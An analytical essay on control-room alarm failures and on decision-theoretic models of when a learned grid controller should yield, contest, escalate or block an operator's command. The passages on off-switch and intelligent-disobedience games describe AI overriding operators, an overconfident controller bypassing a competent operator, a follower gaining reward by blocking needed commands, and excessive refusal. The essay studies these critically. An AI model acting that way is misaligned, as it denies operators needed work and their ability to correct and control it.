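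The official investigation counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Priorities were little help, because engineers had rated 87 per cent of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists among the failings the excessive number of alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when the staff should have shut it down.

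The operators would probably have missed a correct warning from a learned controller if it had appeared as the 276th line in the same list. A single message that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it would have been more useful to them than most of the 275 alarms, but only if they could find it. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws two lessons that would help. Companies should document the operator's response to each alarm and limit the total number of alarms to what the person at the control board can effectively monitor.

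### FirstEnergy: an hour without alarms

Alarms can also fail by going silent, as they did before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. At the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled at about 14:14 while processing a single event. New data piled up, and no further alarms reached the control room. The rest of the energy management system mostly went on collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have scanned their displays by hand if they had known they needed to. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that nobody in the control room understood the problem for more than an hour.

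There were plenty of clues that FirstEnergy's alarms had failed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a line that had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. The server that ran the alarm software failed at 14:41. The stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Pens on the paper charts drew flat lines. The computers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who began repairs but did not tell the operators.

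At 15:05 another line tripped, and FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N-1 secure. Three minutes later the IT staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm software was still frozen, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. When other companies called about failing lines, the operators discounted the reports because their outdated information showed no problem.

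NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause of the blackout, which it attributes instead to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, since FirstEnergy could have installed an alarm for the failure of the alarm system. But it was natural for the operators to assume that a quiet alarm screen meant nothing was wrong, because on most days that is true.

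A learned controller that alerts the operator only when it has a warning would create the same ambiguity. Without a warning, the operator can't tell whether the command passed the N-1 check or the check never ran. A small mark beside each command could show that the check finished and how old its data were, without requiring a response. The mark should disappear if the data stop arriving. The restart at 15:08 also shows that a running program is poor evidence of a working alarm. A better test would send the controller a harmless practice command that should trigger a warning, and confirm that the warning reaches the operator's screen.

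### Attention as a budget

Too many warnings did harm at Milford Haven, and the absence of warnings did harm at FirstEnergy. A controller that learns when to warn needs a way to balance these two risks. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition into which RTE and its research partners built such a method. The 100 participants submitted agents to run a simulated grid of 36 substations.

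The test had 24 week-long scenarios, divided into five-minute steps. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. The agent could switch equipment or change the output of power plants, and it failed the scenario if any customers lost power. The new feature was an alarm that the agent could send when it had little confidence in its own actions. Each alarm named one of three areas of the grid.

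An attention budget, α, limited the alarms. It changed at each step *t* as follows:

- α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> − 1 if the agent sent an alarm
- α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = min(3, α<sub>*t*</sub> + 1.5/288) if it did not

The budget recovered by 1.5 units over the 288 five-minute steps in a day, up to the cap of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for the next. The recovery rate allows an average of 1.5 alarms a day, about a hundredth of the acceptable rate in ISA-18.2. A tight limit makes sense for a controller that is only one of many sources of messages, although the exact figure is a guess about operators rather than a measurement.

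Alarms made up 30 per cent of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest. An agent received the full 100 points for alarms if it survived the week, and −200 if it failed without a valid alarm. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before the failure, to give an operator time to study the problem. Alarms counted only if they came between 10 and 60 minutes ahead, because earlier ones were too vague to be useful and later ones left too little time.

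### A formula that doesn't match its results

For a valid alarm before a failure, Marot and colleagues print a score that falls in a straight line as the timing gets worse:

*S* = 100 × (1 − |*L* − 35| / 25) × *F*

Here *L* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the failure. *F* is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it didn't. Their own results don't fit this formula, but they do fit a version with a squared term:

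*S* = 100 × (1 − ((*L* − 35) / 25)²) × *F*

| Minutes before failure | Linear formula, wrong area | Squared formula, wrong area | Score in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The simulator's code supports the same conclusion. A comment in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, a reward for training agents to send alarms, describes the timing score as a square function. This reward differs from the competition's score because it deducts half the points for a wrong area, while the competition deducts a third. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* shows that the competition used a separate scorer for alarms, so the published results are better evidence.

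The squared version penalises small timing errors less, so an alarm ten minutes off the ideal time loses 16 per cent of its points instead of 40. The penalty for falling outside the window is much larger. An alarm 15 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 24, but an alarm 10 minutes ahead scored −200, the same as no alarm at all. An operator with ten minutes left can't arrange redispatch that takes 15, but could still switch a line, so a real warning at that point would have some value.

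### What the best agents did

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms with credit for the right area | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with less than one unit left | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner used a neural network to predict how its actions would change the margins on the lines, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best ones. It sent an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up chose actions by rules and simulation, and planned only one step ahead. Its alarm rules reacted quickly to any overload, and a learned model could add an alarm when it rated one as at least 70 per cent appropriate.

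In one January scenario, for example, the runner-up used its last alarm 75 minutes before it failed, too early to count, and had no alarm budget left when the danger became clearer. The winner got through the same evening with four switching actions. It failed near the end of the week, but it had saved enough budget to send a valid alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the closest alarm came exactly ten minutes before the failure. Marot and colleagues explain that this often happened just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line, which the agents could not foresee. Some well-timed alarms were partly luck. In two scenarios, both agents ran out of alarm budget at about the ideal moment and would probably have sent another alarm later if they could.

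The alarms were least accurate about location. The two agents named the right area in only one of nine alarms, whereas picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times. Nine alarms are too few to prove that the agents did worse than chance, but an operator who trusted the stated area would usually have started looking in the wrong place.

Needless alarms were also common. The winner ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, including the weeks it failed, so it sent roughly 83 alarms. Valid alarms preceded only five failures, though some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped. The scoring gave the agent little reason to send fewer alarms, because an agent that survived the week received 100 points however many it had sent. A needless alarm mattered only if it used up budget that the agent needed later.

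### Why better controllers are harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two other agents over 24 month-long scenarios. One agent took no action, and the other simulated many possible remedies. The first rule sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if the predicted overload was large enough.

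| Agent | Successful alarms, first rule | Successful alarms, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulates remedies | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

A simple rule can predict when a controller that does nothing will fail, because the causes are obvious. A more capable controller solves the easy problems, so the same rule raises unnecessary alarms about problems the controller is about to fix, and the failures that remain are complicated. Because the old rule may do worse with a better controller, a company that improves its controller will need to test the warnings again.

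No human operator took part in the competition. Each alarm reduces the budget by one unit, whether the operator is idle or busy with alarms from other equipment, and whether or not the alarm proves useful. Marot and colleagues expect trust to grow after a relevant warning and fall after a needless one, but the budget's equations leave this out. The competition therefore shows that designers can train and compare agents under a limit on warnings, but not what that limit should be for a person on shift.

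A hard limit on warnings would also be unsafe in a real control room, since the fourth warning in an evening may be the one that matters. A controller could instead require stronger grounds for each warning as the number of recent alarms rises, but always issue the most serious warnings.

### The later competitions

The 2022 competition turned to a grid with more renewable energy, as *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) recounts. Warnings returned in 2023 as alerts. In an alert, the agent names a line and warns that it may not be able to keep the grid running for the next hour if that line fails. This resembles an N-1 check but also accounts for what the agent could do after the failure. It is also fairer than the 2021 test because the agent no longer has to guess when the opponent will strike.

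RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the points that an agent receives in training after the opponent disconnects a line:

| | Agent had sent an alert | Agent had not |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the next hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

These points imply a threshold for sending an alert. If *p* is the chance that losing the line would lead to a blackout, an alert earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average and silence earns −10*p* + (1 − *p*), so the alert is better when *p* is more than 1/7, or about 14 per cent. At that threshold, six out of seven alerts would be needless even if the agent judged the odds perfectly. Lines that the opponent never disconnects earn no points either way, so an agent can send alerts about them without losing points, although an operator would still have to read them.

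An example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack and sends alerts for the worst cases. The French software company Artelys entered the competition and published its results in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Its agent scored 61.1 for alerts, compared with 49.0 and 46.6 for its two closest rivals. The published totals are consistent with weights of 25 per cent for alerts, 60 per cent for running the grid and 15 per cent for using renewable energy. One rival scored slightly higher than Artelys for running the grid and much higher for using renewables, so the alert scores decided which of the two ranked higher. Artelys reports that it finished first, but van der Sar and colleagues list it second.

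Artelys points out that a perfect agent would never need to send an alert. A controller that rarely sends alerts may be very good, or it may fail to detect its own weaknesses. A company comparing two controllers should therefore look at alerts and failures together.

### What a usable objection contains

An objection to an operator's command is in one respect easier to deliver than the competition agents' warnings about their own limits, because the operator has just entered the command and is already looking at the right equipment. The controller can show the objection beside the command instead of adding it to the alarm list. The objection needs to include the command, the predicted violation, the time left and an alternative.

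Suppose the operator in the three-line example plans to open Line 2 at 14:00 for maintenance, and redispatch takes 15 minutes. At 13:40 the objection might read: "Line 2 is due to open at 14:00. If Line 1 or 3 then fails, the last line will carry 750 MW against a limit of 400 MW. Cutting the transfer to 400 MW first would prevent this overload if redispatch starts by 13:45." An operator can read this in about ten seconds.

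Restating the command guards against slips, much as repeating a spoken instruction does. The message should use operators' names for equipment, not numbers as ACAT did. If the simulation finds 30 violations, the message should show the worst one and a count of the others, and let the operator open the full list with one click.

The warning should show the time left until the Last Time To Decide. That deadline depends on the remedy, so a fixed ideal of 35 minutes would be wrong for many commands. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* notes that switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take a few hours. The message in the example should therefore show 13:45 as well as 14:00.

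The controller should simulate the alternative as carefully as the original command, including the N-1 check, or it may replace one dangerous command with another. When it finds no secure alternative, it should state this in the objection. Otherwise the operator may spend the remaining minutes searching for a remedy that the controller has already failed to find. Cancelling the command is often safe, but not when the grid is already overloaded and needs action soon.

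An objection could even reduce the number of messages on the screen. One overloaded line can set off separate alarms for its current, the voltage at each end and the transformer that feeds it. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* proposes replacing dozens of screens with a single interface that would rank the operator's tasks and show only the information relevant to each. The controller could use such an interface to group the line's alarms under the objection that explains them. The operator should still be able to open the group, since the controller may have misjudged which alarms belong together.

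## What does decision theory say about obeying someone who may be wrong?

Even a clear objection takes some of the operator's time, and most commands don't need one. A controller that doubts a command has to weigh the harm of carrying out a bad command against the harm of delaying or stopping a good one. Decision theory compares such options by their expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Researchers have used it to build small mathematical games in which a machine can follow a person or act on its own judgement. The games leave out nearly everything about a real control room, but they show which assumptions the case for obedience depends on.

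### The value of letting a rational person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies when a robot does better by letting a person stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Both receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing by working against the person.

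Acting at once is worth *E*[*U*], the expected value of *U*. If the robot has to choose alone, the best it can do is therefore max(*E*[*U*], 0). If it waits, a rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The result is *U* in the first case and 0 in the second, or max(*U*, 0), so waiting is worth *E*[max(*U*, 0)]. For every possible value of *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

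*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

Waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the robot loses nothing by waiting and the person's answer always correctly shows which it is.

Suppose a learned controller proposes a switching action with a 90 per cent chance of saving €100 and a 10 per cent chance of costing €500. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = €40. An operator who knew the outcome would veto the action in the bad case, so waiting for the operator's decision has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = €90. The difference of €50 is the expected loss that the veto prevents.

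### How mistakes shrink the advantage

Operators sometimes veto good actions and allow bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any pattern of mistakes. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person judges good actions and bad actions correctly. (Their main formula, as printed, counts the loss when the person correctly vetoes a bad action. Their proof has the right version, which counts it when the person lets the action through.)

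In the switching example, if the operator judges good and bad actions equally well, the advantage shrinks like this:

| Actions the operator judges correctly | Value of waiting (€) | Advantage over acting at once (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 50 |
| 90% | 76 | 36 |
| 80% | 62 | 22 |
| 70% | 48 | 8 |
| 60% | 34 | −6 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the operator is right more than about 64 per cent of the time, and that threshold rises quickly with the controller's confidence. If the controller puts the chance of a good outcome at 99 per cent instead of 90, the operator has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. An overconfident controller would therefore bypass a competent operator and calculate that it was doing the right thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about this and about the opposite fault, in which a controller is so unsure that it asks too often to be of much use.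 As an example of justified confidence, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Operators can deserve deference even if they judge their own certainty imperfectly. *Local Trust*, an essay on the theory of deference, describes a person who is somewhat overconfident when she says she is 75 per cent sure. Letting her decide can still be better than deciding for yourself, whatever the stakes.

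Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model mistakes with a formula in which the person allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>)

where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *β* = 100, an operator would wrongly veto a €100 saving 27 per cent of the time, but would let through a €500 loss only 0.7 per cent of the time. The formula makes expensive mistakes rare, which is a generous assumption about control rooms. At Three Mile Island the operators cut the cooling water because a rising level made this look like the safe thing to do. High stakes don't protect against a mistake if the evidence points the wrong way.

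### One round, free answers and a correct model

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed other assumptions of the off-switch game and found that the result often failed. In one variant, the game lasts 100 rounds. The robot has two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1, and doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action was bad, but it can still gain from the other action in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes that next.

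The proposed remedy is to give the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the robot down. A person who still chooses shutdown must then want the robot off. A control room could make the same distinction with separate controls for cancelling one action and for taking over from the controller altogether. With one button for both, the controller would have to guess which the operator meant.

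Frequent questions also make a controller less useful. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but almost useless. They add that people make more mistakes when they have to approve long plans, so a controller can't solve the problem by asking once about everything.

A more serious weakness is that the robot waits only because it is uncertain. Once it has learned all it can, it may have no uncertainty left and stop deferring. This is harmless if its model is right, but Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot with a wrong model can become convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and dismiss your request for chocolate as a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a system should accept human correction even when its own code contains errors. The off-switch result can't provide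 this, because the same faulty code would calculate whether to wait. An operator therefore needs a way to stop the controller that doesn't depend on the controller's calculations.

### When neither side has all the facts

In the off-switch game, the person knows the true value of the action, but a grid operator rarely does. The operator may know that a crew is on site, while the controller has calculated that a line will overload. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of situation and finds that always deferring to the person can be a mistake, even when that person is perfectly rational.

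In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

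If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking, because the worst result is a harmless failure, and asks only about newer code, which can crash the computer. The user can then also infer from a question that the code is the risky type.

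Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can also make every decision without loss. This is a good argument for having a controller give reasons when it objects. By showing the operator the predicted overload, it gives the person who will decide some of its information. But an operator with half a minute can't absorb 186 simulated line failures, so the transfer is always partial. When communication is partial, giving people better information sometimes makes it optimal for the machine to defer less, because the pair can then coordinate in ways that weren't possible before.

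### Following the order or the intention

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the person reacts. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a situation closer to the problem of a doubtful command, in which the person gives an order and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The person gives a fixed weight to each of several features of an action, such as its cost and risk. The robot can see the features but not the weights. It estimates the weights from the orders it has received, then takes the action that scores highest on its estimate, even if this differs from the latest order.

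Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys. They define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward this robot earns on average. If the robot makes the best possible use of past orders, its advantage is never negative. The advantage is zero only if the robot ends up obeying every order, which happens exactly when the person never makes a mistake.

The robot can make better choices than its supervisor because mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders. Suppose that in 50 similar situations an operator has kept the flow on buried cables at least 10 per cent below the limit. Today's order would leave a cable only 1 per cent below it, although another order at the same price would keep the usual margin. An obedient controller would carry out today's order, but one that infers the operator's preferences would treat it as a probable mistake and choose the alternative.

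In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage grew as it saw more orders, and it obeyed less often. In the long run it followed only the orders that were optimal. When people made more mistakes, the robot had more room to improve on their orders, but it took longer to learn what they wanted because those orders were weaker evidence of it.

These results assume that the robot's list of features is complete. When Milli and colleagues removed features that the person cared about, the robot could do worse than if it had obeyed. Suppose the controller's model includes only line loadings and cost. An operator orders an expensive redispatch to keep the current low on a line beside a repair crew. The controller finds no benefit that justifies the expense, so it substitutes a cheaper plan that sends more current past the crew. More training on similar orders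 wouldn't fix this, because the model cannot represent the operator's reason. Training would only adjust the weights on loadings and cost, and the controller might wrongly infer that the operator prefers higher costs.

Extra features did much less damage than missing ones. A robot that tracked irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage over it. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few. This advice is sensible, but nobody can list in advance everything an operator might learn by telephone.

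They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks, for each one, whether some set of weights could make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot goes on obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. The test depends on estimating the weights by maximum likelihood, under which the robot obeys a first order whenever any weights could justify it.

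Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience until models improve. For grid control, their results support this most strongly in disputes about what the operator wants, such as how much to pay for extra margin, and are less relevant to disputes about physics. If an operator misreads a breaker number, knowing more about the operator's preferences will not make the resulting overload acceptable.

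### Safety traps

Guide dogs learn to refuse a command that would take their handler into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes such a refusal as the last stage of a longer process. The assistant first works out the person's plan, checks it against a standing goal such as safety, and looks for a way to resolve any conflict. For example, a guide robot might suggest another route several streets before a dangerous crossing. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) reduces the problem to a leader who gives commands and a follower who obeys or refuses.

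Each command either reaches the goal, harms the leader, or does neither. The leader can recognise a command that reaches the goal but can't tell harmful commands from those that do neither. The follower can distinguish all three kinds. If the follower obeys, the situation changes as commanded. If it refuses, nothing changes and the leader gives another command. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

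| Event | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The leader reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| The follower refuses a harmful command | 0 | +1 |
| The follower refuses a harmless command | 0 | −1 |
| The follower obeys a harmful command | −1 | −1 |

(The follower's penalty for obeying a harmful command comes from the version of the game meant for training software.)

These payoffs work well for a single command, because the follower obeys if the command reaches the goal and refuses if it would do harm, but they can fail over many commands. Hornig and Mirsky define a safety trap as a set of situations in which no command reaches the goal and every harmless command leads to another situation in the set. The leader keeps trying, but can't tell which commands are harmful and so gives some that are. The follower earns a point each time it refuses one. Reaching the goal would earn it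 nothing and end the game, so it gains by entering the trap and never leaving.

Hornig and Mirsky argue that a skilled leader can prevent this if the goal is reachable. When a command would reach the goal, the leader can repeat it, and the follower loses a point for each refusal until it gives in. The argument is weaker earlier in the game, because a follower could accept losing one point for refusing a harmless, useful step if it expected to gain three by blocking the harmful commands that came next.

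A control room that defines harm too broadly could reward a controller for blocking commands the operator needs to give. Suppose the controller earns a point for blocking any command that would break N-1, and the operator is reconnecting a grid after a blackout, when no available step is N-1 secure. The controller would block each attempt, and its score would rise while customers remained without power. During the 2006 reconnection in Germany, it could have earned a point for each of the eight attempts.

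Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, because designers can then concentrate on safety. This makes the follower simpler to build, but it also makes the trap rewarding. A safer design would penalise the controller for harm that occurs and for useful work it prevents, and give it no credit for refusing. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the situation changes only through commands and that the follower recognises harm without error. On a real grid, a line can overload while the operator and controller disagree, and the controller's judgement of harm may be wrong.

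### An illustrative cost model for one command

The games leave out the options of objecting and then obeying, or of objecting when time is short. A simple calculation can include them. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the command is harmful, which the controller could estimate partly from N-1 checks.
- *H* is the harm if a bad command goes ahead.
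- *B* is the loss from stopping a good command.
- *c* is the cost of the delay while the controller objects and the operator answers.
- *q* is the chance that an objection leads the operator to correct a bad command.
- *r* is the chance that an objection leads the operator to drop a good command.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Yield | *pH* |
| Contest | *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*rB* |
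| Block | (1 − *p*)*B* |

Yielding to a command does harm only if the command is bad. Blocking it, which here means refusing in a way the operator can't override, does harm only if the command is good. Contesting it always does some harm through delay, and more if the operator confirms a bad command anyway or wrongly gives up a good one.

Suppose *H* = 1,000, *B* = 20 and *c* = 2, all in thousands of euros, with *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1. The cheapest response then depends on *p*:

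| Probability of harm | Yield | Contest | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 20.0 | Yield |
| 0.05 | 50.0 | 13.9 | 19.0 | Contest |
| 0.5 | 500.0 | 103.0 | 10.0 | Block |

The best response changes where two options have equal expected loss. Contesting has a lower expected loss than yielding once *p* exceeds (*c* + *rB*) / (*qH* + *rB*), or about 0.5 per cent, and blocking has a lower expected loss than contesting once *p* exceeds about 7.3 per cent. A controller that blocked only commands it estimated were more likely bad than good would set its threshold far too high, because in this example a harmful command does 50 times as much damage as a needless refusal.

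The other quantities matter as much as *p*. Here are the costs at *p* = 0.05 if they change:

| Change | Yield | Contest | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 13.9 | 19.0 | Contest |
| Delay costs 30 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 19.0 | Block |
| Delay costs 30 and stopping a good command costs 1,000 | 50.0 | 135.0 | 950.0 | Yield |

The loss from a delay might be 30 if a line is already overheating and every minute adds to the damage. The loss from stopping a good command might be 1,000 if the command is the last chance to prevent a wider outage. In that case the controller should yield despite a 5 per cent chance of serious harm.

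The higher value of *B* would favour yielding even if the loss from delay were still only 2. Contesting would then have an expected loss of 107, of which 95 comes from the one-in-ten chance that the operator withdraws a vital command because of the objection. If clearer objections reduced that chance, *r*, to 0.01, the expected loss would fall to 21.5 and contesting would again be the best choice. So in an emergency, wording objections so that they don't scare operators out of good decisions may matter more than delivering them a few seconds sooner.

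There is also a simple test of whether contesting can ever be worthwhile. Yielding and blocking cost the same when *p* = *B* / (*H* + *B*), and this is where contesting has its best chance. It is the cheapest response there, or anywhere, only if

*c* < (*q* − *r*) × *HB* / (*H* + *B*)

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is 13.7. The difference *q* − *r* measures how well the operator separates good objections from bad ones. If the operator accepts every objection or dismisses every one, *q* = *r* and contesting wastes time, however short the delay. Escalation fits the same formula with different values. A shift supervisor might take longer to reach (*c* = 10) but judge objections better (*q* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.02). At *p* = 0.05, the expected loss from escalating would be 12.9, slightly less than the 13.9 from contesting.

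Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how *q* can collapse. A warehouse robot plans to lift an item quickly from a high shelf. The move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken, and the supervisor puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30 per cent. On average the move is worth +49, so she would approve it. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. If the supervisor treats the robot's request for a check as routine, she will approve the move anyway. The request would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't make it, and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the move at once. The two cases differ only in what the robot and the supervisor take a request to mean.

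### What the cost model leaves out

The controller's estimate of *p* may be wrong. Uncertainty about *p* does no harm in this model if the estimate is right on average, because each option's expected loss is linear in *p*, but a biased estimate can lead to a much worse choice. If the true probability of harm is 1 per cent and the controller calculates 10 per cent, it will block at an expected loss of 19.8, when contesting would have lost 6.0. If the true probability is 10 per cent and it calculates 0.4 per cent, it will yield at an expected loss of 100, when blocking would have lost 18. Contesting would have come within 6 of the best choice in both cases, so it is a reasonable response when the controller has grounds to distrust its own estimate. The robots with missing features suggest when it has such grounds, since the estimate will be too high for exactly those commands that the operator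 gives for a reason outside the controller's model.

The model also covers only a single interaction between operator and controller. At the lower threshold of 0.5 per cent, 199 of every 200 objections would concern harmless commands. Each objection might be worth its two thousand euros of delay on its own, but together they would encourage disuse. If *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as a result, contesting is no longer the cheapest response at any value of *p*. Repetition can also help. In Tong's repeated version of the game, the supervisor learns to take the robot's requests seriously, either after seeing loads fall or because the robot reserves its requests for real hazards. Automation bias could also make operators less careful with their commands, which would raise *p*.

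Lost trust is also harmful, because operators who resent a controller may work around it or ask the company to remove it. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates how a person's trust in a robot changes with each of the robot's responses. The robot can comply, refuse with or without an explanation, ask for clarification, or propose an alternative. It is rewarded for progress on the task and penalized for each refusal, so endless blocking is less rewarding than in the Intelligent Disobedience Game. Training methods designed for safety still made the robots more prone to excessive caution. Explaining refusals helped sustain trust. The simulated trust is based on people's ratings of short written scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how an operator would feel after a year of working with the same controller.

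A company could add a rough figure for lost trust to the cost model. If lost trust added 30 to the damage from each needless block, the threshold above which blocking does less damage on average than contesting would rise from 7.3 to about 18.5 per cent.

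## When should the controller yield, contest, escalate or block?

The cost model gives a threshold for each command, but operators can't see these thresholds and so can't plan around them. They need to know in advance which commands the controller may refuse and who can lift a refusal. Some engineers would give the operator the final decision on every command. Some researchers would let the controller refuse on stated grounds. A third view, from process safety, is that only separate, simple devices should refuse commands.

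### The operator has the last word

In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC gives the operator the final input. Jalaeian and colleagues apply the same principle to automation in general. Their rule "defer to people" lets a user override the system in any situation, because people stay responsible for the outcome even while the automation is in control. They add that the work should be something people could manage without relying fully on the automation, because an operator who is too busy to intervene doesn't really have control.

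Jalaeian and colleagues also rank how forcefully software can act on a user. The mildest forms display or highlight information. Stronger ones recommend an action, or interrupt the work until the user acknowledges a message. The strongest stop the work until some condition holds, or take over. On this scale, contesting a command is an interruption and blocking it is a hard stop. They advise designers to choose the mildest form that will work, because a forceful message that is wrong can badly degrade people's performance. They revised their rules after 21 practitioners tried them, but still call for tests in practice.

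### The machine may refuse on stated grounds

Mirsky argues that a software teammate limited to strict obedience contributes less than it could, and links the kind of disobedience to how much autonomy the machine has. A tool that only supports the user might correct a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. A machine with more autonomy might refuse one unsafe instruction, and one with still more might take control for a limited time. Such disobedience can be contentious. The control-room equivalent of the legal example would be a controller that moved a switch after the operator had read and rejected its advice. Mirsky says designers should define the boundaries clearly and keep ultimate control over them.

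Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, are more specific about who can overrule a refusal. Their answer depends on the machine's reason for refusing:

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
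| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The main idea is that a person can consent to a risk to themselves, but not on behalf of a worker standing nearby. An earlier passage in the paper is stricter than the table and allows no override when serious harm threatens the user. Each refusal must come with reasons, and a user who overrides one must show authority and accept liability for the result. The paper argues from examples such as robot taxis and household assistants and reports no experiments.

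Two rows of the table fit a power grid badly. Nearly everything an operator does affects people outside the control room, so "unsafe for the environment" could cover routine maintenance as well as a deadly mistake. The last row would let a controller hold back an expensive command until the operator declared an emergency, but operators often spend money to avoid one. Requiring operators to accept liability is also a poor fit, because an employee who would be personally liable for a possible blackout may abandon a correct command.

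### Only fixed interlocks may refuse

An interlock prevents an action unless a fixed condition holds. For example, it can stop an earthing switch from closing onto a live line. Process plants have long kept such protection separate from the software that runs the plant, so that one fault doesn't disable both. Under this arrangement, a learned controller could contest and escalate but could not block.

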